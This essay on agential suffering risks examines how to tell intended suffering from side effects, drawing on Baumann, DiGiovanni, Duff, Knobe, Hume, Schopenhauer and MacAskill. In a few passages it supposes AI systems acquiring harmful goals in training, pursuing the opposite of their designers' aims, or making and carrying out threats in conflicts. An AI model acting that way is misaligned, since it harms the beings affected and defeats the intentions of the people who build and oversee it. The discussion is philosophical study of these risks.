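# Agential s-risks: what counts as intentionally caused suffering, and why it is rare as a goal

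## What suffering risks are and the three ways they could arise

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of a future event that causes suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. S-risks differ from the more familiar risk of human extinction because an enormous number of beings might live in misery even if humanity survives, spreads and grows rich. The field is young, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *‘S-risks’* that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing these risks.

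An s-risk is usually defined as the risk of an event that causes suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", a definition David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They measure significance against expected future suffering, which is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. They count only "action-relevant" suffering, which Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains as suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over, so suffering in a galaxy nobody can reach is excluded.

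To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose the future has a 90% chance of containing 10 units of suffering, a 9% chance of containing 100 and a 1% chance of containing 10,000. Expected suffering is then 9 + 9 + 100, or 118 units. An event that brings about the third future is clearly an s-risk, whereas adding one unit would hardly change the total. The least likely future accounts for most of the expected suffering, which helps explain why people in this field spend so much time on outcomes they consider improbable.

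*S-risk FAQ* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) quotes the relative definition but also describes s-risks as events that would cause suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This second description sets an absolute threshold, which an event could meet without meeting the relative definition. If the future is very large, the suffering an event causes might exceed all past suffering and still be small compared with the suffering we should expect anyway.

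Estimates of how likely s-risks are depend heavily on how the term is defined. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen. But many people use "s-risk" for outcomes so bad that extinction would be better, and the organisation guesses that these are much less likely than extinction.

An s-risk need not be an existential risk, the standard term for an event that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that creates 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. They count this event as an s-risk because the suffering is so vast, but it is not an existential risk because humanity's potential is more or less intact. Conversely, an empty universe would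 be an existential catastrophe that involves no suffering.

### Where such numbers could come from

One planet probably could not hold suffering on this scale, so the argument for taking s-risks seriously begins with space settlement. Althaus and Gloor argue that almost any powerful agent, whatever its goals, would find it useful to settle space, because most resources are there. If even a small share of those resources went to purposes that involve suffering, the total suffering would be enormous. DiGiovanni adds that the settlers might be digital minds, which run on computers and could take fewer resources to produce than animals or people.

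Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude. He counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, and he leaves open whether they feel anything.

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such systems are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that one will have been created by 2050 at 50%. When respondents were asked to assume that the first arrives by 2040, their median estimates implied that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans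 within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Welfare capacity is also not the same as suffering, and respondents reached no consensus on whether these minds would fare well or badly overall, though they leaned slightly towards well. A billion human-sized minds could exist on one planet, but reaching 10^25 would also require space settlement.

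Philosophers and scientists dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the right computation is enough for experience or whether experience needs specific biological mechanisms. Experience cannot be observed from outside, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that different theories could disagree about whether the same system is conscious. Asking the system does not help much either. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Afshin Khadangi (2026) argues that a language model trained on human diaries, fiction and testimony can produce fluent first-person talk of fear or pain without any subject who feels it.

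In support of the possibility of artificial sentience, Baumann imagines a surgeon replacing the neurons of a sentient brain, one at a time, with functionally equivalent chips. It is hard to say when sentience would stop. He grants that this does not settle the debate, but thinks moral concern requires only that artificial sentience cannot be ruled out. If artificial sentience is impossible, s-risks are much less likely but still possible, because settlers could also take suffering animals to other planets.

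### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018, updated 2022), Baumann sorts s-risks by the way they come about.

In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. For instance, an advanced AI system might run many detailed simulations to predict what other agents will do. If the simulated individuals are sentient, large numbers of them may suffer. The agents responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

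In an *agential* s-risk, an agent intentionally causes the suffering. Baumann's simplest example is sadism. Some future agents might, like some humans, take pleasure in inflicting pain, and new technology could multiply the harm they do.

A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth endure hunger, disease and predation. If lives like theirs were common on many planets, that would be a natural s-risk. If humans had put the animals on those planets, the same suffering would count as incidental, because the classification depends on how the suffering came about.

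Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, since nobody has observed alien life. But DiGiovanni points out that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not rule out sentient animals on other planets. Baumann does not say which kind accounts for the most expected suffering. He also warns that his examples together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest arising in ways nobody has thought of.

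80,000 Hours counts the case of a powerful actor who feels "indifference to other groups" as an agential s-risk, while Baumann classes indifference under incidental s-risks. Baumann's classification is better for judging how rare agential s-risks are. Indifference to the suffering of outsiders is common, so if it counted as intent, the claim that agents rarely intend suffering would be false.

Factory farming is the standard example of suffering as a by-product. Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, about 1.85% more than in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on United Nations data. The count leaves out animals that die of disease or accident before slaughter, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains. It also leaves out fish, which the UN records only by weight. Our World in Data's *How many animals are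 factory-farmed?* (2023) gives a central estimate of 111 billion farmed fish, within a range of 39 to 216 billion. It also gives a rough estimate that 74% of land livestock live on factory farms.

As Baumann puts it, the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to involve miserable conditions. The industry did not set out to make these animals miserable, and farmers who could raise contented chickens at the same cost would lose nothing they wanted.

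Even so, Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come true. To qualify, he says, an event would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. If the number of animals is taken as a crude measure of suffering, an increase of three orders of magnitude, to a thousand times the present toll, would mean about 88 trillion land animals a year. Because the threshold is relative to current suffering, no existing practice could meet it, however bad. But factory farming does show that ordinary commercial motives, without malice, can produce suffering on the largest scale that present technology allows.

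### Ends, means and side effects

The difference between incidental and agential s-risks depends on the everyday distinction between ends, means and side effects. An *end* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A *means* is something an agent brings about to achieve an end. A *side effect* is a result that plays no part in achieving the end, even if the agent foresees it.

If a rider whips a horse because he enjoys its pain, the pain is his end. If he whips it to make it run faster, the pain is a means to winning the race, and he has no other interest in it. If he rides with a badly fitting saddle because he will not pay for a better one, the pain is a side effect, and he would win just as well without it. He causes the pain intentionally in the first two cases. On a cosmic scale, suffering caused in either of those ways would be agential, and suffering caused as a side effect would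 be incidental. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an experiment that works only if its subject is in pain.

Émile P. Torres uses the phrase "agential risk", without the "s", differently. Torres, who wrote *Agential Risks* (2016) as Phil Torres, applies it in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) to agents who are willing to destroy the world and gain the technology to do so.

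### The claim that such goals are unlikely

DiGiovanni thinks it unlikely that "any given agent" would have the goal of causing suffering on purpose, but he adds that researchers have identified mechanisms by which agential s-risks could arise, and that most of these mechanisms have precedent. These include cruel people who gain power, the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, AI systems that acquire harmful goals in training, and conflicts in which one side inflicts suffering to pressure the other.

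The wording is careful, and it is easy to read too much into it. "Any given agent" means an agent picked without knowing anything special about it, so the claim can be true even if a few agents in a large population want suffering, or if one of them rules a country. "Goal" is also loose, since an agent can aim at suffering as an end or as a means, and a reason for thinking the first is rare may not apply to the second. The motives have historical precedents. Dictators have been cruel and states have punished people savagely, but none of them had the power to act on such motives at anything like an astronomical scale.

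How hopeful to be about the long-term future depends partly on whether suffering really is rare as a goal. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that s-risks will stay low because agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with limited resources) have put the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor think that is far too high, partly because good values do not guarantee good outcomes. Factory farming, for example, developed even though most people wish animals no harm. So if hardly anyone ever wants suffering, we have reason to worry less about agential s-risks, but not much less about incidental ones.

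Many people expect suffering to decline as technology makes it easier to avoid. This is a reasonable hope when suffering is a side effect, because a society that can grow meat without animals, for example, has less reason to keep them in cages. Baumann points out that this reasoning does not apply to suffering caused by malice or escalating conflict. Someone who wants a victim to suffer has no use for a painless substitute, and better technology may make him more effective at causing suffering.

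The claim also affects which dangers to work on, because reducing one kind of s-risk can increase another. DiGiovanni gives the example of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Success would make it less likely that an uncontrolled system runs vast numbers of suffering computations for its own purposes, which is an incidental s-risk. But it could also give a malevolent person a powerful technology that follows their instructions. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings has a similar drawback. It should reduce suffering caused by neglect, but if a training error makes an AI system seek the opposite of what its designers wanted, a system trained to care about more beings could harm more of them. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how likely it is that a powerful agent will want others to suffer.

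## How to tell intended suffering from a side effect

Whether agents often intend suffering depends on what counts as intending it, and the published definitions of an agential s-risk differ on this.

### Three definitions

According to Baumann, an agential s-risk arises when an agent "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm". The word "wants" describes a motive, and it fits a sadist much better than it fits an interrogator who hurts prisoners for information but would rather not. Baumann's account of incidental s-risks supports this reading, since he says they arise without anyone trying to cause suffering "per se", which normally means for its own sake.

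DiGiovanni calls an s-risk agential if it is "intentionally caused by some intelligent being". "Intentionally" describes the causing, so the being doesn't have to want suffering for its own sake, and the interrogator qualifies. DiGiovanni's examples support this reading. He writes that AI systems could have the creation of suffering as an "intrinsic or instrumental goal", and he includes conflicts in which systems cause harm as a tactic although none of them wants it intrinsically.

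Taken literally, Baumann's definition covers only suffering as an end, while DiGiovanni's also covers suffering as a means. But Baumann's examples include threats meant to force the other side to yield, and whoever makes such a threat would usually prefer never to carry it out. So their views probably differ less than their definitions.

80,000 Hours has the loosest wording, because it names indifference among the causes of agential s-risks. This makes more sense in context, since the organisation first says that these risks come from "actors intentionally causing harm", and indifference can explain why someone is ready to use suffering as a means. A ruler who cares nothing for a minority may torture its members to get confessions. He may also let them starve because grain sells for more abroad, but in that case he doesn't intend their hunger. The passage doesn't explain how to tell these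 cases apart. It also lists "negative-sum strategic interactions", dealings that leave the parties worse off in total. This raises a similar problem, since a price war can hurt every firm in it without any of them aiming to cause suffering.

### Direct intention, oblique intention and the test of failure

R. A. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) quotes a distinction drawn by the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. A farmer who crowds hens into cages to save money, knowing they will probably suffer, obliquely intends their suffering. An interrogator who tortures a prisoner for information directly intends the pain, because he acts in order to cause it.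 Direct intention therefore includes means as well as ends.

Duff proposes a "test of failure" to separate intended effects from side effects. An agent intended an effect she expected if she would regard her action as a failure had the effect not happened. Otherwise, it was only a side effect.

Duff applies the test to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The plan would have gone no worse if everyone had survived, so Barrett did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain of them. A court still convicted him of murder, on the grounds that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. Duff also discusses Mrs Hyam, who set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. The plan would have failed if Mrs Booth had not been afraid, so Hyam intended the fear. She did not intend the deaths that the fire might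 cause, since her plan did not need them.

An effect can also be welcome without being intended. Duff imagines a teacher who fails a bad essay and is pleased that this will hurt the student, who has annoyed him. If he grades the essay purely on its merits, and would think he had done his job well even if the grade didn't hurt her, he does not intend to hurt her.

An s-risk could have the same structure. Suppose a ruler needs labour for his mines and sends the people who live nearest, whom he hates. He is glad that they suffer, but this makes no difference to what he does. On Duff's test their suffering is a side effect, even though the ruler has the kind of wish that makes people worry about agential s-risks. A count of everyone who would like others to suffer could therefore include people who don't act on that wish.

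Duff sets two conditions for acting *because* one wants a result. The person would not act this way without both wanting the result and believing the action might achieve it, and she would switch to another action if she thought it would achieve the result much more efficiently. The second condition is the most useful part of the theory for predicting behaviour. If a method stops causing suffering, an agent who intends suffering has a reason to look for another method, unlike one who merely tolerates it. Duff mentions a similar point about criminals, that someone who intends harm may be more dangerous than someone who only foresees it, because he is more likely to try again if he fails.

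The distinction also has a long history in ethics, in the doctrine of double effect. This is a principle about when someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect. Chappell, in *What Have I Done?*, quotes the usual four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
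4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The second condition rules out harm as an end, and the third rules out harm as a means. A factory farmer who is indifferent to his animals can meet both and still fail the fourth, because cheap meat may not be a serious enough reason for harming them. So calling an s-risk incidental does not excuse whoever causes it.

Many people seem to share the intuition behind the doctrine. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a well-known experiment with 6,842 people. They found that 71% thought it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to save the five. The comparison probably exaggerates how much people care whether a death is a means or a side effect, because pushing someone also involves physical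 contact. In the original study, by Marc Hauser and colleagues, the figures for these two stories were 89% and 11%, but for another pair, in which nobody pushes anyone, they were 72% and 56%.

### The problem of closeness

The test of failure is easy to abuse, because an agent can describe his aim so narrowly that it excludes the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Duff imagines someone who beheads a person to test a new guillotine and insists that he intended only the beheading, not the death. Our interrogator could similarly say that he intended to give the prisoner a strong urge to make something stop, since that was all he needed to get him to talk, but did not intend the urge to feel terrible.

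A strict version of the test lets him get away with this. *The possibility test for intentions* (Pruss, 2020) sets out a rule that writers on double effect often use. If it is logically possible for an action with a certain intention to succeed fully without some effect, then the intention does not include that effect. Pruss derives the rule from two premises. First, an intention that includes an effect includes it essentially, so an intention without that effect as part of it would be a different intention. Second, an action done with an intention that includes an effect cannot fully succeed unless the effect occurs. Together, the premises imply that if an intention includes an effect, no possible action with that intention fully succeeds without it. So if full success without the effect is possible, the intention does not include it.

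The derivation works, but logical possibility is a very easy standard to meet. The idea of a person surviving without a head arguably contains no contradiction, so the man with the guillotine could still claim that he intended only the beheading and that the death was a side effect.

Duff looks for a less generous test. He considers counting an effect as intended if the intended result logically entails it, but finds it unclear whether beheading entails death in that sense. He also considers what the agent is aiming at. Someone who blows up an airliner in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo cannot say that he aimed only at the plane, because destroying a plane includes destroying what is in it. Duff also suggests that two effects are inseparable if one could not possibly occur without the other. He admits that he is uncertain about all this and that we may have to deal with problems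 case by case.

In one of his examples, a soldier shoots at a fleeing suspect to stop him escaping. The soldier cannot call the injury a side effect, because the shot stops the suspect only by injuring him. The same applies to the interrogator, since pain makes prisoners talk because it feels bad. A reasonable rule is to treat suffering as a means whenever the plan works by making the victim feel bad, however the agent describes it.

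Artificial minds would make the rule harder to apply. Suppose researchers simulate a panicking crowd and need the simulated people to run just as frightened people do, but do not care whether anyone feels the fear. If a computer could produce the running without the feeling, the feeling is a side effect. But some theories hold that fear is the state that makes a frightened person run. If those theories are right, the researchers need the fear, and it is hard to say that they do not intend it.

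### Why "intentionally" is a risky word

Duff distinguishes intending an effect from bringing it about intentionally. He argues that, in ordinary speech, people intentionally bring about whatever they intend, and also any side effect they expected that gave them a reason not to act. So if Barrett was sure that his bomb would kill, he killed intentionally without intending to kill. On this view, calling an effect intentional partly means holding someone responsible for it. That would explain why people use the word differently when the effect is good. An employer who opens a factory in a poor area because labour is cheap does not intentionally help the unemployed, even if he knows he will help them.

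Joshua Knobe later found the same pattern in what people say. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had *not* helped intentionally.

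Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. In one version he sends his soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% of readers said he intentionally put them in danger. In the other he moves them out of the line of fire, and 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

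These were small samples of whoever happened to be in the park, but the result has mostly replicated. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap: 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 92.5% said the help was not intentional. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two more successful replications. At least one study did not find the effect. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tested sixteen scenarios on 416 Iranian students. With only 26 students per scenario, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in any one of them, but its results suggest that the effect may depend on the story or the population.

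Schmidt-Petri and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether people who call the harm intentional are making a mistake. If Duff is right, they are not, because they are correctly holding the chairman responsible. But the chairman was indifferent to the harm. He would have been just as satisfied if the environment had been unharmed, yet a large majority say he harmed it intentionally. If we read DiGiovanni's definition in this everyday sense, it includes suffering caused by indifference, such as that in factory farming. To exclude such cases, "intentionally caused" has to mean that the agent intends the suffering, either as an end or as a means.

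The experiments are also a reason to be careful with historical evidence. People who call an atrocity intentional may mean only that the perpetrators knew what would happen and deserve the blame, which leaves open whether anyone wanted the victims to suffer.

### A procedure for classifying cases

Most cases can be sorted with three tests.

1. **Failure.** Imagine that the agent carries out its plan and, unexpectedly, nobody suffers. Would the agent think the plan had failed? If not, the suffering is a side effect.
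2. **Substitution.** If the plan would have failed, imagine that the agent gets the same further result in some painless way. Would it be satisfied? If so, the suffering is a means. If the agent would still feel that something was missing, the suffering is an end.
3. **Condition.** If the suffering is an end, change the facts about the victim. Would the agent still want a victim who turned out to be innocent, or to be on its own side, to suffer? If not, the preference is conditional.

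The failure test is needed before the substitution test because substitution alone cannot separate a side effect from a means. The factory farmer and the interrogator would both be happy with a painless route to what they want.

The table applies the tests to simple versions of seven cases. The last two columns show whether each case is agential under a narrow definition, which counts only suffering sought as an end, and under a broad one, which also counts suffering used as a means.

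| Case | Role of the suffering | Agential (narrow)? | Agential (broad)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave labour | Side effect | No | No |
| Whipping slaves so that they work faster | Means | No | Yes |
| Simulations run for research | Side effect | No | No |
| Entertainment for people who want to see real pain | End | Yes | Yes |
| Punishment for deterrence | Means | No | Yes |
| Punishment as desert | End, on condition of guilt | Yes | Yes |
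| An executed threat | Means | No | Yes |

Real cases are harder to classify. DiGiovanni writes that the suffering slaveholders cause is generally not intentional, except for corporal punishment. This seems right about exhaustion and disease, since a planter whose workers stayed healthy would still have his cotton. But forced labour also depends on workers fearing what will happen if they stop. That fear is a form of suffering, and the system would collapse without it. So slavery as an institution uses some suffering as a means even when nobody is being physically punished.

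The whipping may have more than one motive. Duff discusses a man who returns a lost wallet to get a reward but would have returned it anyway because it was the right thing to do. Similarly, an overseer might whip people both to speed up the work and because he enjoys it. The tests must then be applied to each motive separately, and the same pain can be both a means and an end.

Suffering in research can also be either a means or a side effect, depending on the experiment. Baumann puts research under incidental s-risks, although he describes the suffering as "instrumental for information gain", which sounds like a means. Someone who simulates the evolution of life on other planets to get an accurate forecast loses nothing if the simulated animals feel nothing, but someone who tests a painkiller needs a subject in pain. On the broad definition, a vast programme of experiments like the painkiller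 trial would be an agential s-risk, even if the researchers hated what they were doing.

Baumann also classes cruel entertainment as an incidental s-risk, citing gladiator fights and public executions as precedents, but it belongs there only when the audience does not need the cruelty to be real. Some spectators come for the skill and danger and would enjoy a convincing fake just as much. A spectator who would be disappointed to learn that the victims were actors wants real suffering, and if he enjoys it he is a sadist, whom Baumann classes as agential. The organiser may not share that taste, but if his customers pay to see real pain, he needs it to make a profit, so for him it is a means.

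The tests can distinguish between purposes of punishment that look the same from outside. If the aim is to keep a dangerous person off the streets, a comfortable prison is enough, and any misery is a side effect. If the aim is to discourage that person from offending again, the punishment has to be unpleasant, so the suffering is a means. Other people are deterred by the belief that prisoners suffer, so a state that could fake the suffering convincingly would not need prisoners to suffer for this purpose, though the deception would be hard to keep up in practice. Someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would reject the fake, because for that person suffering is an end. This end is normally conditional, since the wish for suffering should disappear if the prisoner proves to be innocent.

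By the time an agent carries out a threat, the target has already refused to give in, and hurting the victims will not change that. If the agent goes ahead so that others will believe its future threats, the suffering is still a means to something else, but if it acts out of anger, the suffering may have become an end in itself.

When suffering is a means, as in whipping, deterrence, threats and some experiments, whether it counts as intended depends on whether we use the narrow or the broad definition. The broad definition is better because Baumann and DiGiovanni both want to include threats. But it makes the claim that agential s-risks are unlikely harder to defend, because how often agents will find suffering *useful* depends more on their circumstances than on their tastes.

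### Sadism and spite

Even among agents who want something bad for others as an end, there are different things they might want. In psychology, sadism is the trait of enjoying other beings' pain. Some writers on s-risks use the word more widely, for any intrinsic preference for suffering, with or without enjoyment and with or without conditions. Spite, in the sense that some researchers on conflict between AI systems give the word, is the wish to frustrate another's preferences as an end. (Psychologists usually mean a willingness to harm someone else even at a cost to oneself. Biologists mean something close to that, behaviour that harms another organism at a cost to the one doing it, whatever the motive.)

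A father who wants his daughter's murderer to suffer because he thinks the man deserves it may get no pleasure from the thought. He is a sadist in the wide sense, but he does not have the personality trait. Using the same word for him and for a man who tortures cats for fun would be misleading, so "sadism" here means only the trait, and "intrinsic preference for suffering" covers both men.

Someone can be spiteful without being a sadist in either sense. For example, a woman might ask before she dies that nobody ever cut down the oak in her garden. Her neighbour then buys the house and cuts down the tree only because she wanted it to stand, knowing that she cannot suffer from this.

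Sadism can also occur without spite. A penitent asks someone to whip him because he believes pain will cleanse him. The person who agrees enjoys hurting him and would be disappointed if it did not hurt. She wants him to suffer, so she is a sadist in both senses, but she is giving him what he asked for.

In everyday life the motives usually occur together. Someone who makes a show of eating steak in front of a vegetarian is probably hoping for a reaction, and would be disappointed if the vegetarian did not mind. Spite without interest in the victim's feelings, like that of the man with the oak, is probably rare among humans. A purely spiteful agent could still cause enormous suffering, because the wish not to suffer is one of the strongest that most beings have, and frustrating it means making them suffer.

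## Why suffering is seldom wanted for its own sake

There are three main arguments that few agents want suffering as an end. The *motivational asymmetry* is that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do bad for its own sake. The *counting argument* is that most goals an agent could have have nothing to do with suffering. The *argument from usefulness* is that causing suffering usually takes resources and gains the agent nothing.

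### Hume and Schopenhauer on malice

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" has perhaps never existed in any human heart. He doubted only that people want suffering unconditionally, and accepted that interest, revenge and envy can set them against one another. Someone who hurts a rival to get his job is using harm as a means to something else. Revenge and envy may make suffering an end, but only if the victim has done something wrong or has something the other person lacks.

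Hume's evidence is everyday behaviour. He suggests that nobody out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as readily as on the pavement. He also imagines a purely malicious creature, which would be upset by anything that helped mankind and pleased by disorder and misery. If Nero was cruel by choice, rather than from constant fear and resentment, he must always have preferred his brutal henchman Tigellinus to Seneca and Burrhus, the advisers who tried to restrain him.

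Hating all happiness is a demanding test of malice, so showing that nobody meets it does not show that sadists are rare. A man who tortures cats for fun may still be glad that his town has a good hospital. He isn't Hume's purely malicious creature, because most of his feelings are normal, but he wants some animals to suffer even though they have done nothing to him.

Arthur Schopenhauer thought much worse of people. In *The Basis of Morality* (1840, available in English on Project Gutenberg), he lists malice as a basic human motive alongside egoism and compassion. An egoist will harm anyone, but only as a means to his own advantage. A malicious person makes other people's misery "the end in itself" and harms them as much as he can. Schopenhauer thinks that nobody is completely free of malice, and that we fail to notice it because the law and the need for a good name restrain people.

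Hassan (2025), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, explains how Schopenhauer can call malice common when torturers are so rare. Malice comes in degrees, from teasing and practical jokes up to murder, and what people do with it depends on their circumstances. Nero had the means to hurt people on a large scale. Most people with similar feelings are too weak to act on them, or too afraid of the consequences.

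Part of this disagreement is only about classification. Schopenhauer counts envy, anger and the thirst for revenge as forms of ill will, while Hume treats envy and revenge as exceptions to his claim. Schopenhauer also thinks egoism is the stronger motive. He says the state restrains the egoism of nearly everyone, the malice of many and the cruelty of "not a few". His most lurid example is an egoist who would kill someone just to grease his boots with the fat. Any other grease would serve this man equally well, because he has no interest in his victim's pain.

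Hume thinks most people behave decently because they care about one another, while Schopenhauer thinks it is largely because they fear punishment and disgrace. The difference matters for s-risks because an agent powerful enough to cause one may have nobody left to fear. If Schopenhauer is right, the good behaviour of ordinary people is little evidence of what they would do with that much power. But his view is hard to test, because any act of kindness can be explained as malice held back by fear. Neither philosopher had measurements of how common cruelty is, though psychologists have since tried to provide them.

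Another possibility is that malice is a form of self-interest. Schopenhauer himself writes that malicious people are in torment and hurt others for relief. The philosopher Julian Young concludes from this that malice is disguised egoism, since the victim's pain is a means to the torturer's relief. Immanuel Kant had also denied that humans, unlike devils, can harm others without any self-interest. If they are right, the motivational asymmetry follows almost automatically, because even a sadist wants suffering only for what it does for him.

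Hassan's reply borrows from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who argued that not all kindness is selfish. We enjoy helping someone only because we already care about them, so the enjoyment can't be the whole motive. Similarly, a person who enjoys another's pain must already want it. Hassan suggests that people may begin by lashing out for relief and gradually come to want cruelty for its own sake, although he admits that Schopenhauer never explains this change in detail. Like the spectator who wants real suffering, Hassan's malicious person would be disappointed to learn that the victim was an actor.

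I think Hassan has the better of this argument, but for judging s-risks not much depends on it.

 A person who can feel better only when others are really in pain is dangerous whichever way we describe his motive.

### MacAskill's argument for optimism

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the asymmetry to argue that the long-term future is more likely to be wonderful than terrible. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument in its ninth chapter is roughly this:

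1. People sometimes produce good things because they are good, but rarely produce bad things because they are bad.
2. A future close to the best or the worst possible would probably come about only if powerful agents aimed at it.
3. So a near-best future (a "eutopia") is much more likely than a near-worst one (an "anti-eutopia").

MacAskill acknowledges how much evil there has been, but argues that people have typically committed even the worst atrocities as a means to something else or as a side effect, and that sadistic acts may have been partly a way to keep power and show status. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he found it believable that humanity could get its risks under control, think for a long time about what is valuable and then try to create it. He found it very hard to believe that everyone would get together and decide to make the worst possible world. However, he describes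 both theoretical arguments of this kind and arguments from historical trends as "pretty weak" evidence.

The first premise is less relevant to s-risks than it looks, because wanting suffering is different from wanting what is bad. Hassan mentions the philosopher Jason Baehr's distinction between opposing the good as such, like Satan in *Paradise Lost*, and opposing a particular person's wellbeing. Almost nobody opposes the good as such, but a sadist wants his victim's pain because he enjoys it, and an avenger wants it because he thinks it is just. Neither does something bad because it is bad, and the avenger even believes he is doing good. MacAskill's premise could therefore be true of everyone even if millions of people wanted somebody to suffer. To show that agential s-risks are unlikely, we need the stronger claim that people rarely want suffering as an end, and the fact that almost nobody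 opposes the good as such is not much evidence for it.

The conclusion is also not enough to justify optimism about the future as a whole. MacAskill accepts that the worst possible world is worse than the best is good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best. But he judges that the greater likelihood of eutopia matters more.

MacAskill's more recent essays keep the premise about motives but make the conclusion less important. In *Better Futures* (2025), he still expects agents to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. But he argues, partly with Fin Moorhouse, that a near-best future is a narrow target that humanity will probably miss even if it avoids catastrophe. He roughly estimates that a future in which we survive will be less than 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. If near-best futures are also unlikely, it matters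 less that they are likelier than near-worst ones, and it matters more what happens in the futures that nobody set out to create.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also estimates that, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, bad things like suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. At a weight of 10, a future with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering only breaks even. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce, but he is far from certain.

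### Persson and Savulescu's reply

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people rarely or never do bad things just because they are bad. Their explanation is that something good in itself, such as pleasure, cannot on its own attract us in one case and repel us in another, so if our reactions differ, some further property must make the difference. Presumably the same is true of pain, so when someone welcomes another person's pain, we should look for something else about the situation, such as what the victim has done. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how often such properties are present, and some, such as guilt and rivalry, are very common.

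They mainly object to inferring outcomes from motives. Even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, they point out, a less extreme but still bad future might be the most likely of all. Suppose, for illustration, that a near-best future has a 5% chance, a near-worst one 0.01% and a fairly miserable one 60%. Eutopia is then 500 times as likely as anti-eutopia, but the fairly miserable future is still the most likely of the three.

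Some argue that bad futures are likely because it is easier to harm than to benefit. A living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can make the whole fail. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill or injure many people today, but almost nobody could save as many. Chances to do so, such as by stopping a terrorist from setting off a bomb, are rare and depend on what other people do. Humans have also built weapons that could kill billions, but no device that could do a comparable amount of good.

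People care most about themselves and those close to them, and will often accept a large harm to strangers for a small benefit to their own side. A government might start a nuclear war to gain power or wealth without wanting anyone to suffer. The harm would be a means or a side effect, as MacAskill says it was in past atrocities, but the victims would suffer just as much as if it were the goal.

Persson and Savulescu add that harm tends to be more intense and to last longer. Fear can grow into terror, but hope has no equally intense form, and anger can build into a rage that gratitude never matches. They expect this capacity for anger to lead to excessive revenge, one of Hume's exceptions, in which suffering may be an end. As for duration, a good life needs a constant supply of food, shelter and medicine, while hunger and disease occur without any effort. Death and many injuries are permanent.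 They admit that this permanence would be a benefit in a hellish world, where painlessly ending all life would prevent suffering for good, but longtermists hope for a future that is better than no future.

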